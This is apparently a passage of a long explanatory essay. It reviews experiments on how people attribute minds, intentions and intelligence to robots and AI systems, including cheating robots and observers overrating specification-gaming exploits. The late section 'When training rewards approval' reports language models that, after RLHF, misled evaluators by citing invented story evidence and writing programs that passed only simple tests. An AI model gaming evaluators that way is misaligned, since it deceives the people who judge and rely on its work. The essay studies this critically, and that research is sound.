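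In another of their experiments, participants watched short films of a puppy, a humanoid robot, a mobile alarm clock and some animated shapes. They wrote about two of the four as if these were human and about the other two objectively, then rated how well they understood each one and could predict its behavior. They felt more confident about the two they had humanized. Waytz notes that this was a feeling of mastery, and that nobody knew whether participants' predictions actually improved.

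So a story about what the boat wants may make it feel predictable before anyone has made a prediction, as with Dennett's lectern. The effect also complicates the theory, because unpredictability leads people to see minds in things, and this then makes them seem more predictable. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* therefore calls the relationship potentially bidirectional.

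Waytz helped devise the theory and run these studies. His summary that they provide "considerable evidence" for it fairly describes a consistent set of results from one group of collaborators, but other researchers have had less success finding such evidence.

### A robot that would not nod along

Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019), in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, tested the same prediction with a robot in the room. They recruited 54 people, mostly students at Leiden University, and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. Each person completed two sessions of head movements with the robot. In one session, the person and robot mirrored each other, and in the other they avoided mirroring. The robot led for half the participants and followed for the other half.

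The researchers had two competing predictions. People should anthropomorphize the robot more when it moves out of step with them if unpredictability makes people see minds, and more when it moves in step if similarity does. The team measured anthropomorphism with questionnaires, including one that asked whether the robot could have intentions, and with a game in which the participant divided money between herself and the robot. They also used a reaction-time task meant to detect how much a person takes a partner into account.

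Moving in or out of step with the robot did not change people's questionnaire answers, how much money they offered it, or the reaction-time effect of interest, although people responded more slowly overall after moving out of step with a robot that led. People who saw the robot as more humanlike offered it more money, which suggests that the measures detected something.

The experiment did not repeat the earlier ones, and its result has several possible explanations. The researchers acknowledge that their design may have been poor. They planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one. Both predictions could also be true. If mirroring raises anthropomorphism through similarity and lowers it through predictability, the two effects might cancel out. The experimenters also told the participants who led that the robot would avoid copying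 them, so these participants already had an explanation for its odd movements. If the need to explain drives the effect, having an explanation should weaken it. The same should hold for viewers of an exploit who know how the search loop works, though this experiment did not test that.

### Scientists in a hurry

Researchers are usually the first to see an exploit, and their training might protect them from mistaking it for general intelligence. Deborah Kelemen of Boston University has studied the related habit of explaining natural things by a purpose. Young children do this freely and tend to think that rocks and trees exist for a purpose.

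Adults also tend to see purpose in nature when they have to answer quickly. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *Human function compunction*, had people judge whether explanations were correct at a fast pace, a moderate pace or with no time limit. Those under time pressure accepted more false explanations that appealed to a purpose, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. They made no more mistakes than the others on control sentences, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes, so haste had not simply made them careless.

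Kelemen then repeated the test on physical scientists with Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston, in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2012). They recruited 80 scientists from research universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT, and gave some of them a time limit. The comparison groups included undergraduates and college graduates of the scientists' age without advanced degrees, according to Boston University's *The Religious Brain* (2012). The scientists rejected teleological explanations in principle, but they too accepted more of the false ones when they had to hurry.

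The physical scientists' training helped somewhat, since they accepted fewer than the students did. But The Psychologist reports that in a follow-up, academics in the humanities did about as well as the physical scientists and showed the same increase under time pressure. Long education in general, rather than knowledge of physics, seems to have protected the scientists.

*The Natural Design Default* (2013), an article in the university magazine *Bostonia*, concluded that eminent researchers cannot escape a deep-seated belief that natural phenomena exist for a purpose. This conclusion is too strong, because a scientist who accepts a sentence in a few seconds but would reject it on reflection has had a tempting first thought rather than a belief. The sentence about the sun is also partly true, since warmth does nurture life, and a hurried reader might be agreeing with that part. The control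 sentence about floodwater has no similarly tempting part.

The result applies only partly to exploits, because a purpose-based explanation is less wrong for an optimizer than for the sun. The boat circles because circling earned points in training, while no benefit to anyone explains why the sun shines. A researcher who hastily gives that explanation for the boat has said something defensible. She goes wrong if she then moves the purpose from the training process to the boat and supposes that the boat has the points in mind. Kelemen's studies did not test for that step, since someone can accept that the sun shines to nurture life without thinking that the sun has a mind.

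However, time pressure plausibly contributes to the mistake, because people watch and share exploit clips quickly. If reflection keeps physicists from accepting false explanations based on purpose, a short clip with a striking caption gives viewers little opportunity for it.

### What participants mean by a mind

*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) collects 155 studies from the experimental literature on robots. Across these, people tended to attribute fewer mental states to computers than to robots, and fewer to robots than to humans. The strength of this pattern seemed to depend on whether the machine interacted socially. Other influences included the robot's appearance and behaviour, and the observer's age and motivation.

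On that scale, observers should be unlikely to see a mind in a video game boat, which has no face and does not respond to them. They should be more likely to see one in a humanoid that slides along on its hips. Exploits by robots with bodies may therefore be more misleading than exploits by programs, even where the same kind of search produced both. The review does not test this or measure how large any of these influences are.

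Thellman and colleagues also found that the studies conflict because they draw on different sources of evidence. People's questionnaire answers can differ from what their behaviour or brain activity suggests. For example, in an older experiment by Clifford Nass and his colleagues, people who evaluated a computer gave kinder answers when they typed them into that same computer than when they used another machine or paper. They treated it politely, as if it had feelings to hurt, though few of them would have said that it did.

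Galvez and Hanono (2024) looked for valid and reliable questionnaires on whether people attribute minds to humanoid robots. They reviewed 501 papers, included 11, and concluded that no standard instrument exists. Two studies that both report "more anthropomorphism" may therefore have measured different things.

Even a good questionnaire might not reveal what people believe. Someone can take the intentional stance towards a chess program without thinking that it really wants anything. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that few studies of human-robot interaction have explicitly investigated whether people think robots' minds really exist. Most researchers record the mental words that people use. This is a serious gap for a study of exploits, because someone who says "the boat wants points" may mean it literally or as harmless shorthand.

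### From a mind to an ability

An observer who overrates an exploit is judging ability, but most of these experiments asked about intentions, feelings or consciousness. Pohl and colleagues also asked for ratings of intelligence. They filmed small, boxy wheeled robots moving among cardboard cubes. In each of five experiments, 80 participants from the UK watched five short videos of one robot and five of another, then rated both on sliders from 0 to 100. The experimenters called the robots "entities" to avoid suggesting anything about them.

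In the second experiment, two robots were meant to differ only in where they stopped. One always parked in the gap between two cubes that stood close together, while the other stopped beside cubes in no particular pattern. Viewers rated the first robot as more efficient, better at learning and more sensitive to its surroundings, with more agency and more capacity for experience. They also rated it as more intelligent on one of the two intelligence scales, but the difference on the other could easily have been due to chance. Pohl and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person seem better in every way. If viewers respond to exploits in the same way, a single sign of purpose would be enough to make a machine seem clever in ways they have not observed.

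In the first experiment, one robot ran into a cube and pushed it along, and the other stopped as soon as it touched the cube. Viewers rated the first robot's effect on its surroundings higher, at about 67 on average against 37. But they thought the second robot was more intelligent and had more agency, apparently because the first seemed to blunder into things. This result fits badly with the paper's abstract, which describes increased attribution for "any one of the examined minimal characteristics". Striking behaviour does not always make viewers think a robot is more intelligent, and an exploit that looks clumsy may well lower their estimate. A person steered all of these robots by remote control, so, as in 1944, there was a real mind behind the movements.

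Other research suggests how people who ascribe an intention to something could come to ascribe an ability to it as well. Waytz cites Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe (1997), who found that calling an action intentional often implies that the person had the skill to do it. People wouldn't normally say that a beginner who sinks a lucky basketball shot from the far end of the court did so intentionally, even if she wanted to. Other researchers found that people who believe a performance comes from skill often expect it to continue. When experimenters described the stock market in human terms, as though prices were trying to climb, people became more confident that its trends would last.

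Together, these findings suggest that an observer who sees a surprising clip would infer an intention from it, then infer a skill from the intention, and then expect more success. Each step has some evidence, but the evidence comes from different experiments on different subjects, and Waytz says that the last step needs more research. In that last step, the observer also expects only that the boat will keep scoring well in its lagoon, which is usually correct. None of the participants in these experiments had to judge whether a machine that did one surprising thing could do a different thing well.

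## Experiments with robots that cheat

In 2010 Elaine Short, Justin Hart and two colleagues at Yale programmed a humanoid robot called Nico to play rock-paper-scissors and to cheat against some participants. Several groups have since run similar experiments. These are closer to exploit-finding than the studies of moving shapes and unpredictable gadgets, because the machine wins by breaking the rules. One group also asked people how intelligent the cheating machine was.

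### Rock-paper-scissors

Each of Short's participants played 20 rounds. Some played an honest robot. For others, the robot declared itself the winner of three rounds it had lost or tied. For the rest, it did the same but also changed its hand to the winning gesture. According to Hart's lecture slides, *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, people who played the honest robot were bored, and people who heard only the false announcement took it for a malfunction. Those who saw the hand change called it cheating, became more engaged and attributed more agency to the robot.

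The robot claimed the same undeserved wins in both versions, so the participants lost equally. But a false announcement is easy to explain as a fault, since the robot may have misread somebody's hand. A hand that changes to the right shape just after a loss is harder to explain that way. It still isn't overwhelming evidence of a plan, because a hand that switched at random to one of the other two gestures would win half the time, and would win three times out of three in one case out of eight. An exploit resembles the changed hand more than the false announcement, because the odd behaviour really does produce the score.

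The participants who saw an intention were partly right, because a researcher was operating the robot from out of sight. This is a common method in robot studies, called the Wizard of Oz technique.

In 2015 Alex Litoiu and his colleagues varied what the robot gained by changing its hand. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes four versions of their experiment, in which the robot cheated to win, to lose, to tie from a winning position, or to tie from a losing position. People were more likely to treat the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other version, both during the game and afterwards.

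The general effect of unpredictability cannot fully explain this result. A robot that throws away a win is at least as surprising as one that steals a win, yet people saw it as less of an agent. Evidently it also mattered whether the robot benefited, and an exploit always benefits the system that uses it.

### Does a cheating robot look more intelligent?

For *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (2014), Ullman, Leite and colleagues filmed games of Battleship, in which each player hides ships on a grid and tries to hit the opponent's ships by calling out positions. One player, called Kevin, was either a person or a Nao, a small humanoid robot. In one video, Kevin played honestly. In the other, Kevin broke the rules by moving a ship out of the line of fire, and called a hit a miss. Kevin won both games.

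The researchers recruited 200 adults online and kept 179 after excluding people for reasons such as not understanding the rules. Of these, 87 watched the human and 92 watched the robot. Everyone saw both the honest and the dishonest video, with half of them seeing the honest one first, and rated Kevin after each on scales from 1 to 7. The intelligence score combined ratings of "intelligence" and "cleverness", and the trustworthiness score combined fairness, honesty and trustworthiness.

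| Average rating | Honest human | Cheating human | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |

Cheating made the robot look slightly more intelligent and the human slightly less so. If cheating affected both players' ratings equally, a difference at least this large between the two effects would occur by chance in about one in a hundred experiments. This is evidence only that cheating affected the two players' ratings differently. Ullman and colleagues report no separate test of the robot's gain, and cheating made no significant difference to rated intelligence across both players together. The robot gained only 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, while the same cheat lowered its trustworthiness rating by more than three points.

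The researchers had expected people to rate the robot below the human, and were surprised that even the honest robot was rated higher. They suggest that viewers compared each player with a typical member of its kind, so a rating of 5.22 probably means "very smart for a robot". They also suggest that cheating raised the rating because it seemed novel in a robot. If so, the effect should fade as people see more robots cheat. They left testing this to a later study with repeated encounters.

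"Cleverness" made up half of the score, and a viewer may call a trick clever without thinking highly of whoever performs it. Viewers also had some reason to rate the cheating robot higher, because a robot that cheated on its own would need to know everything an honest player knows, and also that moving the ship would save it. If they made a mistake, it was to think the robot had acted on its own when the scene was staged.

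The intentionality ratings fit poorly with the idea that people infer a skill from an intention. Cheating raised the human's intentionality rating by 0.79 points and the robot's by only 0.38, yet it was the robot whose intelligence rating rose. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the researchers concede that the question may have confused people. Still, viewers may be able to think a machine is clever without seeing much more intention in it than before.

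### Cheating, cursing and insults

Yasuda and her colleagues tested whether people react to cheating differently from other rudeness. They had 80 people each play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a Nao robot that an experimenter controlled remotely. The first and last ten rounds were normal. In the middle ten, the robot did something unusual the first two times it lost. With 20 of the participants, it changed its hand and announced that it had won. With another 20 it swore, and with another 20 it told them that they "still suck at this game". In the control group, it said that it needed to stretch its hand, then opened and closed it.

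All three offences provoked visible emotion. People who heard the swearing or the insult were more often amused, while those whom the robot cheated were more often angry, confused or surprised, and also talked to it more. On average, the two rounds with the unusual behaviour accounted for 35 percent of the words spoken by people in the cheating group, compared with 15 percent in the insult group, 10 percent in the swearing group and 7 percent in the stretching group.

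The researchers took talking as a sign that people saw the robot as an agent. That is doubtful here, because a robot that has just cheated to win a round, unlike one that has sworn, gives people something to dispute.

The written answers after the game are better evidence. Two coders who did not know which group an answer came from judged whether it described the robot as an agent, as in "The robot is cute and full of tricks". People in the cheating group described it as an agent significantly more often than the control group did, and more often ascribed beliefs, intentions or desires to it. However, the cheating group did not differ significantly from the swearing and insult groups on either measure. According to the abstract, "only cheating elicits a significantly stronger prolonged perception of agency". This is true compared with hand stretching, but readers could easily take it to mean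 that cheating also had a stronger effect than swearing or insults. With 20 people in each group, a real difference could have gone undetected. The robot also repeated the same curse or insult each time, which may have made it seem more mechanical.

Participants also rated how knowledgeable the robot was, the experiment's closest measure of ability. Yasuda and colleagues report a significant gain over the control only for the insulting robot, not the cheating one. That gain was barely significant and could easily be a fluke, since participants rated several traits.

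A 2019 comparison of human and robot cheaters gives another reason not to read too much into people's reactions during a game. Participants were hostile to the cheating robot but not to the cheating human, and found playing with the robot more uncomfortable. Yet they rated the robot as less competent and less of an agent than the human. The researchers thought the robot's ratings were lower mainly because robots are less humanlike to begin with.

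In an earlier experiment, a robot called Robovie wrongly told students that they had found too few items in a scavenger hunt to win a $20 prize. Most of them argued with it, according to Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*, and about 65 percent of the 40 students held it at least somewhat morally accountable. On the whole, they considered it less accountable than a person but more accountable than a vending machine.

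### Three explanations for the effect

Litoiu and his colleagues proposed that people evolved a "cheating detector" to protect them from exploitation, and that it makes them quick to infer an agent when they see cheating.

Another possible explanation is negativity bias, the tendency to look for someone behind bad events more than behind good ones. *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (Morewedge, 2009) showed this bias in money games. A robot that cheats to win also makes its opponent lose, which may make the opponent more likely to see the robot as an agent.

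The last explanation is based on social norms. Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, point out that nobody concludes that a graduation speaker loves billowy black gowns because she is wearing one, since custom explains it. Someone who wears one to a café must have a personal reason strong enough to outweigh custom. Observers therefore learn more about a person's mind when that person breaks a norm than when they follow it. In one of the paper's experiments, 300 students read stories, including one in which a company chairman approves a plan with a 25 percent chance of harming the environment. The industry standard allowed a risk of up to 45 percent in some versions and only 5 percent in others. Across the stories, students found it more appropriate to call the side effect intentional when the plan broke the standard, though the plan and the result were the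 same.

Negativity bias alone can't explain Short's results, because people lost just as much from the false announcement as from the changed hand. It also doesn't easily explain the Battleship results, since viewers of those videos had lost nothing and still rated the cheating as more intentional. If breaking a norm were enough, cheating to lose should have had the same effect as cheating to win. A cheating detector would explain that difference, but it should also have responded strongly when the robot turned a loss into a tie, because the robot gained by depriving the person of a win.

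A version of the norm explanation probably fits best. People may see an agent when a motive explains the rule-breaking better than a fault does. If a robot changes its hand to the winning gesture, wanting to win explains the change, while a robot that changes to a losing gesture seems broken. Cheating to turn a loss into a tie remains a problem for this explanation, since the motive there is nearly as obvious.

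If this is right, people who watch an exploit will see a purpose in it, because the points look like an obvious motive and a high score doesn't look like a fault. But neither a motive nor a fault explains why the CoastRunners boat circled. The norm explanation also assumes that the rule-breaker knows the rule, which was true of the chairman but not of the boat.

### Robots that attack and robots that lie

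Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, found that bad behaviour can make a robot seem to have less of a mind. In their first experiment, 125 people read about a caregiver robot and an old man who trips. Those who read that the robot attacked him rated it lower on agency and consciousness than those who read that it failed to support him. In their third experiment, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked the old man or ran to help him. The kick lowered ratings of agency, consciousness and the capacity to feel for both robots and humans. The researchers connect this with dehumanization, in which people deny human qualities to wrongdoers.

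According to the abstract, people "consistently" attributed less mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones, but the second experiment does not fit this well. The researchers showed 112 people a still picture of a robot attacking the man with a club, reaching out to him or doing nothing. Ratings of agency and consciousness did not differ significantly. The attacker scored lower than the helper on capacity to feel (2.67 against 3.39 out of 7), but the robot that did nothing scored lower still, at 2.42. Helping may have raised the robot's apparent mind more than attacking lowered it.

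The conflict with the cheating studies is also smaller than it looks. The agency scale covered planning and memory, but also understanding other people and knowing right from wrong. Someone who has watched a robot kick an old man will rate it lower on the last two, whatever they think of its planning. When Swiderska and Küster asked separately about intention, viewers of the animations rated the kick as much more intentional than the help (6.30 against 4.52). So a robot can seem to act on purpose and still score low on a scale of mind, and a result for "agency" depends heavily on whether the researchers measured perceived intention or perceived mind.

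*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) had 50 people judge an AI system and its user after a harmful outcome. Consistent with the intention ratings, they considered the AI more blameworthy and better able to foresee the result, rating its foresight at 67.9 on average against 38.1 for the user. Yet only 6 percent mentioned the system's capability when they explained their answers, while 20 percent mentioned its autonomy, which suggests that people can blame a machine without thinking much about how capable it is.

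People also apply the word "lie" to robots about as readily as to humans. For *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) recruited 399 people and analysed the answers of 333. Participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. Ken thinks the manager is in her office but tells a guest that she is out. When the statement was false, 92 percent said that Ken had lied, whether he was human or robot, and they ascribed an intention to deceive to both about equally often. When the manager had in fact gone out without Ken's knowledge, 75 percent still said that the human had lied and 64 percent said so of the robot, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also blamed the human and the robot about equally.

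But the story says that the robot "thinks" the manager is in and "knows" that she does not want to be disturbed. Readers only had to accept this and apply the ordinary meaning of lying. The experiment shows that they will accept such descriptions, but it does not show that they would have inferred these thoughts from the robot's behaviour. Kneer cites related work in which most people, when given the choice, declined to put a machine's "knowledge" in quotation marks, which suggests that people mean at least some of this talk literally.

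### From a scripted cheat to an exploit

The cheating robots were mostly humanoids that spoke, but most exploits come from programs that don't speak or have a human shape. People may not need a human shape to see agency in a machine, though. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Cicero as having more agency than the Alexa and Siri voice assistants or a Roomba vacuum cleaner, and slightly more than chatbots such as ChatGPT. Cicero scored highest of all, but it averaged only 39 out of 100.

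In *Scammed By Robots*, a 2025 experiment, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had 48 participants bet chocolate coins on the position of a card. One robot shaped like a desk lamp gave advice while another acted as dealer. Half the participants got correct advice in all ten rounds. The rest got nine correct tips and then a wrong one in a final double-or-nothing round, which lost them everything. In interviews afterwards, 16 of these 24 people said that the lamps had worked together to deceive them. One participant said, "it was their plan all along". Only two called the bad tip a mistake.

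The researchers had encouraged that reading by having the lamps turn to each other and make a celebratory gesture together after the wrong tip. Everyone who received a wrong tip also saw the celebration, so the experiment can't show how many people would have suspected a plot from the error alone.

People also rated the adviser as less competent when it gave the wrong tip, whereas viewers of the Battleship videos rated the cheating robot as more intelligent. Heimann Saadon and colleagues think that feelings of betrayal may have outweighed any admiration. A simpler explanation is that the adviser gave a wrong answer, while the cheating in Battleship visibly helped the cheater win.

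The larger difference between this cheating and an exploit is how each came about. In the experiments by Short, Yasuda and Heimann Saadon, people chose the trick in advance and a hidden operator carried it out, so it worked on the first attempt. Inferring a purpose is reasonable under those conditions, and there was one, although it was the experimenters' purpose. To test whether people allow for the many failed attempts behind an optimizer's exploit, researchers would have to show them an exploit that really came from training and tell only some of them how many attempts it took.

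## Experiments and surveys on how people judge AI ability from what they see

The people who watched robots cheat mostly judged whether the machine acted on purpose. In more recent experiments, people saw an AI system succeed or fail at one task and then predicted how it would do at another. This is closer to what someone does after watching an AI system find an exploit. Their predictions depended on how similar the two tasks seemed and how hard each would be for a person.

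### Judging a machine by what people find hard

A pupil who solves a hard problem can usually solve the easy ones as well. Two Harvard economists, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people carry this rule over to machines, a habit they call human projection. In their model, an observer explains every success and failure by a single underlying ability. The observer also judges how hard a task is for an AI partly by how hard it is for people:

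perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection. It is 0 for someone who ignores human difficulty and 1 for someone who relies on it completely.

An invented example shows how the rule works among people. Suppose a strong student solves 98 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones, while a weak student solves 90 percent of easy problems and 10 percent of hard ones. An observer who doesn't know which student she is watching considers each equally likely, so she puts the chance of success on a hard problem at 35 percent. She then sees one answer and applies Bayes' rule.

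| What she sees | Chance that the student is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a hard problem | 86% | 53% |
| Success on an easy problem | 52% | 36% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 31% | 25% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 17% | 18% |

Judging ability mainly by successes on hard tasks and failures on easy ones is sound for students, but it misleads observers when a machine finds different tasks hard than people do.

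Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured human difficulty by the share of adults who got each problem wrong. ChatGPT solved 82 percent of the problems, more than the average person, but it failed about as often on problems that nearly everyone could solve as on those that most people got wrong.

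The researchers then asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve a set of problems, and 222 others to predict whether a randomly chosen person would. Everyone tried each problem before making a prediction. The first group gave ChatGPT about a 90 percent chance of solving the easiest problems and about a 65 percent chance of solving the hardest. These estimates were too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones.

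Next, participants learned whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and revised their prediction for another. As the model predicts, a success on a hard problem raised their prediction more than a success on an easy one. The researchers' estimates imply a difference of about 13 percentage points between a typical hard problem and a typical easy one. For failures, the corresponding difference was only about 5 points.

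However, people always predicted performance on a hard problem. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that success on a hard problem may have impressed people partly because it resembled the next one. This part of the study also doesn't test whether people infer success on an easy task from success on a hard one.

In another of their experiments, participants had to assign problems either to people, who solved 78 percent of the easy set and 23 percent of the hard set, or to an AI that solved 66 percent of both. The best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants first made 60 practice choices and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. Some worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and seemed to type its answers. Others worked with a "black box" that the instructions described in the passive voice.

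In the final choice, 34 percent of the Morgan group gave everything to the AI, compared with 15 percent of the black-box group. The best plan was chosen by 55 percent of the Morgan group and 73 percent of the black-box group. So a good number of people who had watched the AI beat humans at hard problems still trusted it with easy ones that it handled worse than humans did.

These figures come from 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, fewer people also handed everything to the black box, but the share making the best choice didn't rise. Dreyfuss and Raux think many in that sample had misjudged which set was harder, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" the second time. Full projection also can't describe most participants. The theory predicts that someone with λ = 1 will never settle on dividing the work, because they believe whoever is better at one set must be better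 at the other, but more than half of the Morgan group divided it.

### From hard problems to exploits

None of these participants saw an exploit, so applying the results to exploits is an extrapolation, though an easy one to make. The CoastRunners boat's well-timed circling would take a person some planning and practice, presumably more than steering round the course to the finish. A viewer who judges both tasks on one scale of difficulty will conclude that a boat that can circle like this could easily finish the race, but this boat never did.

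A viewer can overrate the boat just by assuming that what is hard for people is hard for programs, even if she doesn't think the boat has a mind or wants anything.

Projection can also make an exploit look stupid. The boat catches fire and rams other boats, which even a beginner would try to avoid, and an observer who focuses on these failures would probably rate the program very low. The same clip might lead one viewer to overestimate the program and another to dismiss it, depending on which part each found more striking. Researchers could test this by showing people different excerpts and asking how well the boat would do on a new course.

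### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the pessimistic half of the idea outside the laboratory, with a chatbot named Dewey on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a parent's question to one from a set whose answers people have already checked, so its advice is sound, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one the parent asked.

The researchers recruited 905 people who were parents, were expecting a child or were trying to have one. Each participant read five real exchanges. The first three contained useful answers and the last two useless ones. For half the participants, the useless answers were mistakes a person might make, such as replying to a question about car seat brands with advice on where to install the seat. The other half saw stranger mistakes, such as a reply about baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds as equally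 useless.

The strange mistakes lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80 percent more than the ordinary mistakes did, and their trust by 75 percent more. At the end, 39 percent of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the others. Only 1.3 percent of the first group and 3.3 percent of the second used the chatbot within three weeks. That difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about 6 people compared with 15.

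We would be right to worry about a person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food. When Dewey did this, the mistake showed only that its measure of similarity between texts differs from ours, and users rated most of its answers as very useful. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection irrational, since people who know almost nothing about a system need a starting point, and they know human performance best.

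### How far people generalize

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines whether people expect ability in one field to carry over to another. Its survey used questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature, arithmetic and logic puzzles. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such judgements.

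For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. This is evidence against the idea that one impressive answer makes people expect general competence. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people assume separate abilities for separate fields, and expect skill in mathematics to extend to physics but not to literature. If so, someone impressed by an AI's exploit in a boat-racing game might expect it to do well in other racing games without expecting it to write an essay.

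Because most pairs did not change people's estimates, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to find pairs that would, and showed people more of those. They then used the trained model to predict reactions to 10,000 random pairs. It predicted a 46 percent chance that a person would revise an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one. Both figures are probably too high because the model was trained on an unusually informative sample, but the survey responses also suggest that failures affect people's opinions of a system more than successes do.

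Some of the generalizations were wrong. After seeing Llama 2 work out an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic sum, which it then got wrong. In another case, it kept track of football players who were swapping positions but failed on an almost identical puzzle. In MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024), Rambachan says that such models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would". According to the same article, participants were much better at generalizing about other people than about the models.

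Vafa and colleagues also report that more capable models can perform worse when mistakes are more serious, because their good answers make people overconfident, but the evidence for this is weak. They calculated how well predicted human beliefs matched the real answers of eight models, giving wrong answers more weight as the stakes rose. GPT-4 had the highest score when the stakes were lowest and the lowest score when they were highest, but at the highest stakes all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392. The beliefs in this calculation also came from the trained model, since participants never learned which system they were judging.

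*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that people generalize freely. In the study, 270 American Reddit users saw an AI assistant that displayed either one function or three. Those who saw three thought the assistant could do more kinds of things, but the display had no reliable effect on how intelligent, human-like or trustworthy they found it. People who rated the assistant as more versatile also tended to rate it as more intelligent, but this is only a correlation between answers given at the same time, and a generally favourable impression could have raised both.

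### Predicting a machine with an unfamiliar strategy

Exploits often look strange because an optimizer has found a way of acting that people don't use. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) happened to study such a case in *Human control redressed*. They used reinforcement learning to train a network to play lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires small engines to land a spaceship between two flags. People tend to steady the ship above the landing area and then lower it. The network usually landed the ship outside the flags and slid it along the ground until it was between them, which met the goal even though nobody had specified this method.

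In the experiment, 119 students each played 30 practice rounds. They then watched the first half to three quarters of 20 landings by the network and 20 by a human operator, and guessed whether each would succeed. In both sets, 60 percent of the landings succeeded. The students were right about the human roughly 68 percent of the time and about the network roughly 59 percent, so for the network they did no better than if they had answered "success" every time.

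The students didn't notice the difference and estimated about the same score for themselves on both. Their guesses were equally poor whether or not they knew which landings came from the network, which suggests that the unfamiliar flying caused the errors, rather than the students' attitude to AI. But the experiment compared only one network with one style of human play, so it can't show that unusual strategies in general are harder to predict.

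The students had played the game, had money at stake and only had to choose between two outcomes. Someone watching a clip of an exploit has usually had no practice and never has to make a prediction, so she is even less likely to find out that she couldn't have predicted the outcome well.

### When training rewards approval

In all these experiments, the system's behaviour was fixed before people judged it. Language models, however, often learn partly from human judgements, as the simulated gripper did. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains them to score well with a reward model, a second program that imitates people's ratings.

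Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects human evaluators' judgments. For a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For a programming task, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after training and didn't tell the evaluators which version they were judging.

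Training barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators accepted their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up. The evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before training and 65 percent afterwards. Their acceptance rate for wrong programs rose by 18 points. Some of the new arguments attributed invented evidence to the story, and some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

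The training reward explains the programming result. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Training therefore favoured programs that handled simple cases, whether or not they handled the rest.

Wen and colleagues list the CoastRunners boat as an exploit that does not mislead, which is right in their sense because nobody who watched the boat would think it had finished the race. The trained models in their study misled evaluators about whether the task had been done. Those evaluators went wrong at an earlier step than a viewer who recognises an exploit but overrates the machine that found it.

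Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the training for the reading task was badly flawed. They inspected the code and found that the reward model never received the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. The language model received stories cut so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could improve its score only by becoming more persuasive. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen whole stories either, but their paper doesn't mention the cuts.

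Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the reading task with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 percent to 72 percent, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. So the missing text explains why the original model failed to learn, but may not fully explain why it became misleading.

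Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they agree that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect. It does much less to weaken the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from a model whose training had rewarded convincing arguments.

### Does human-like wording raise expectations?

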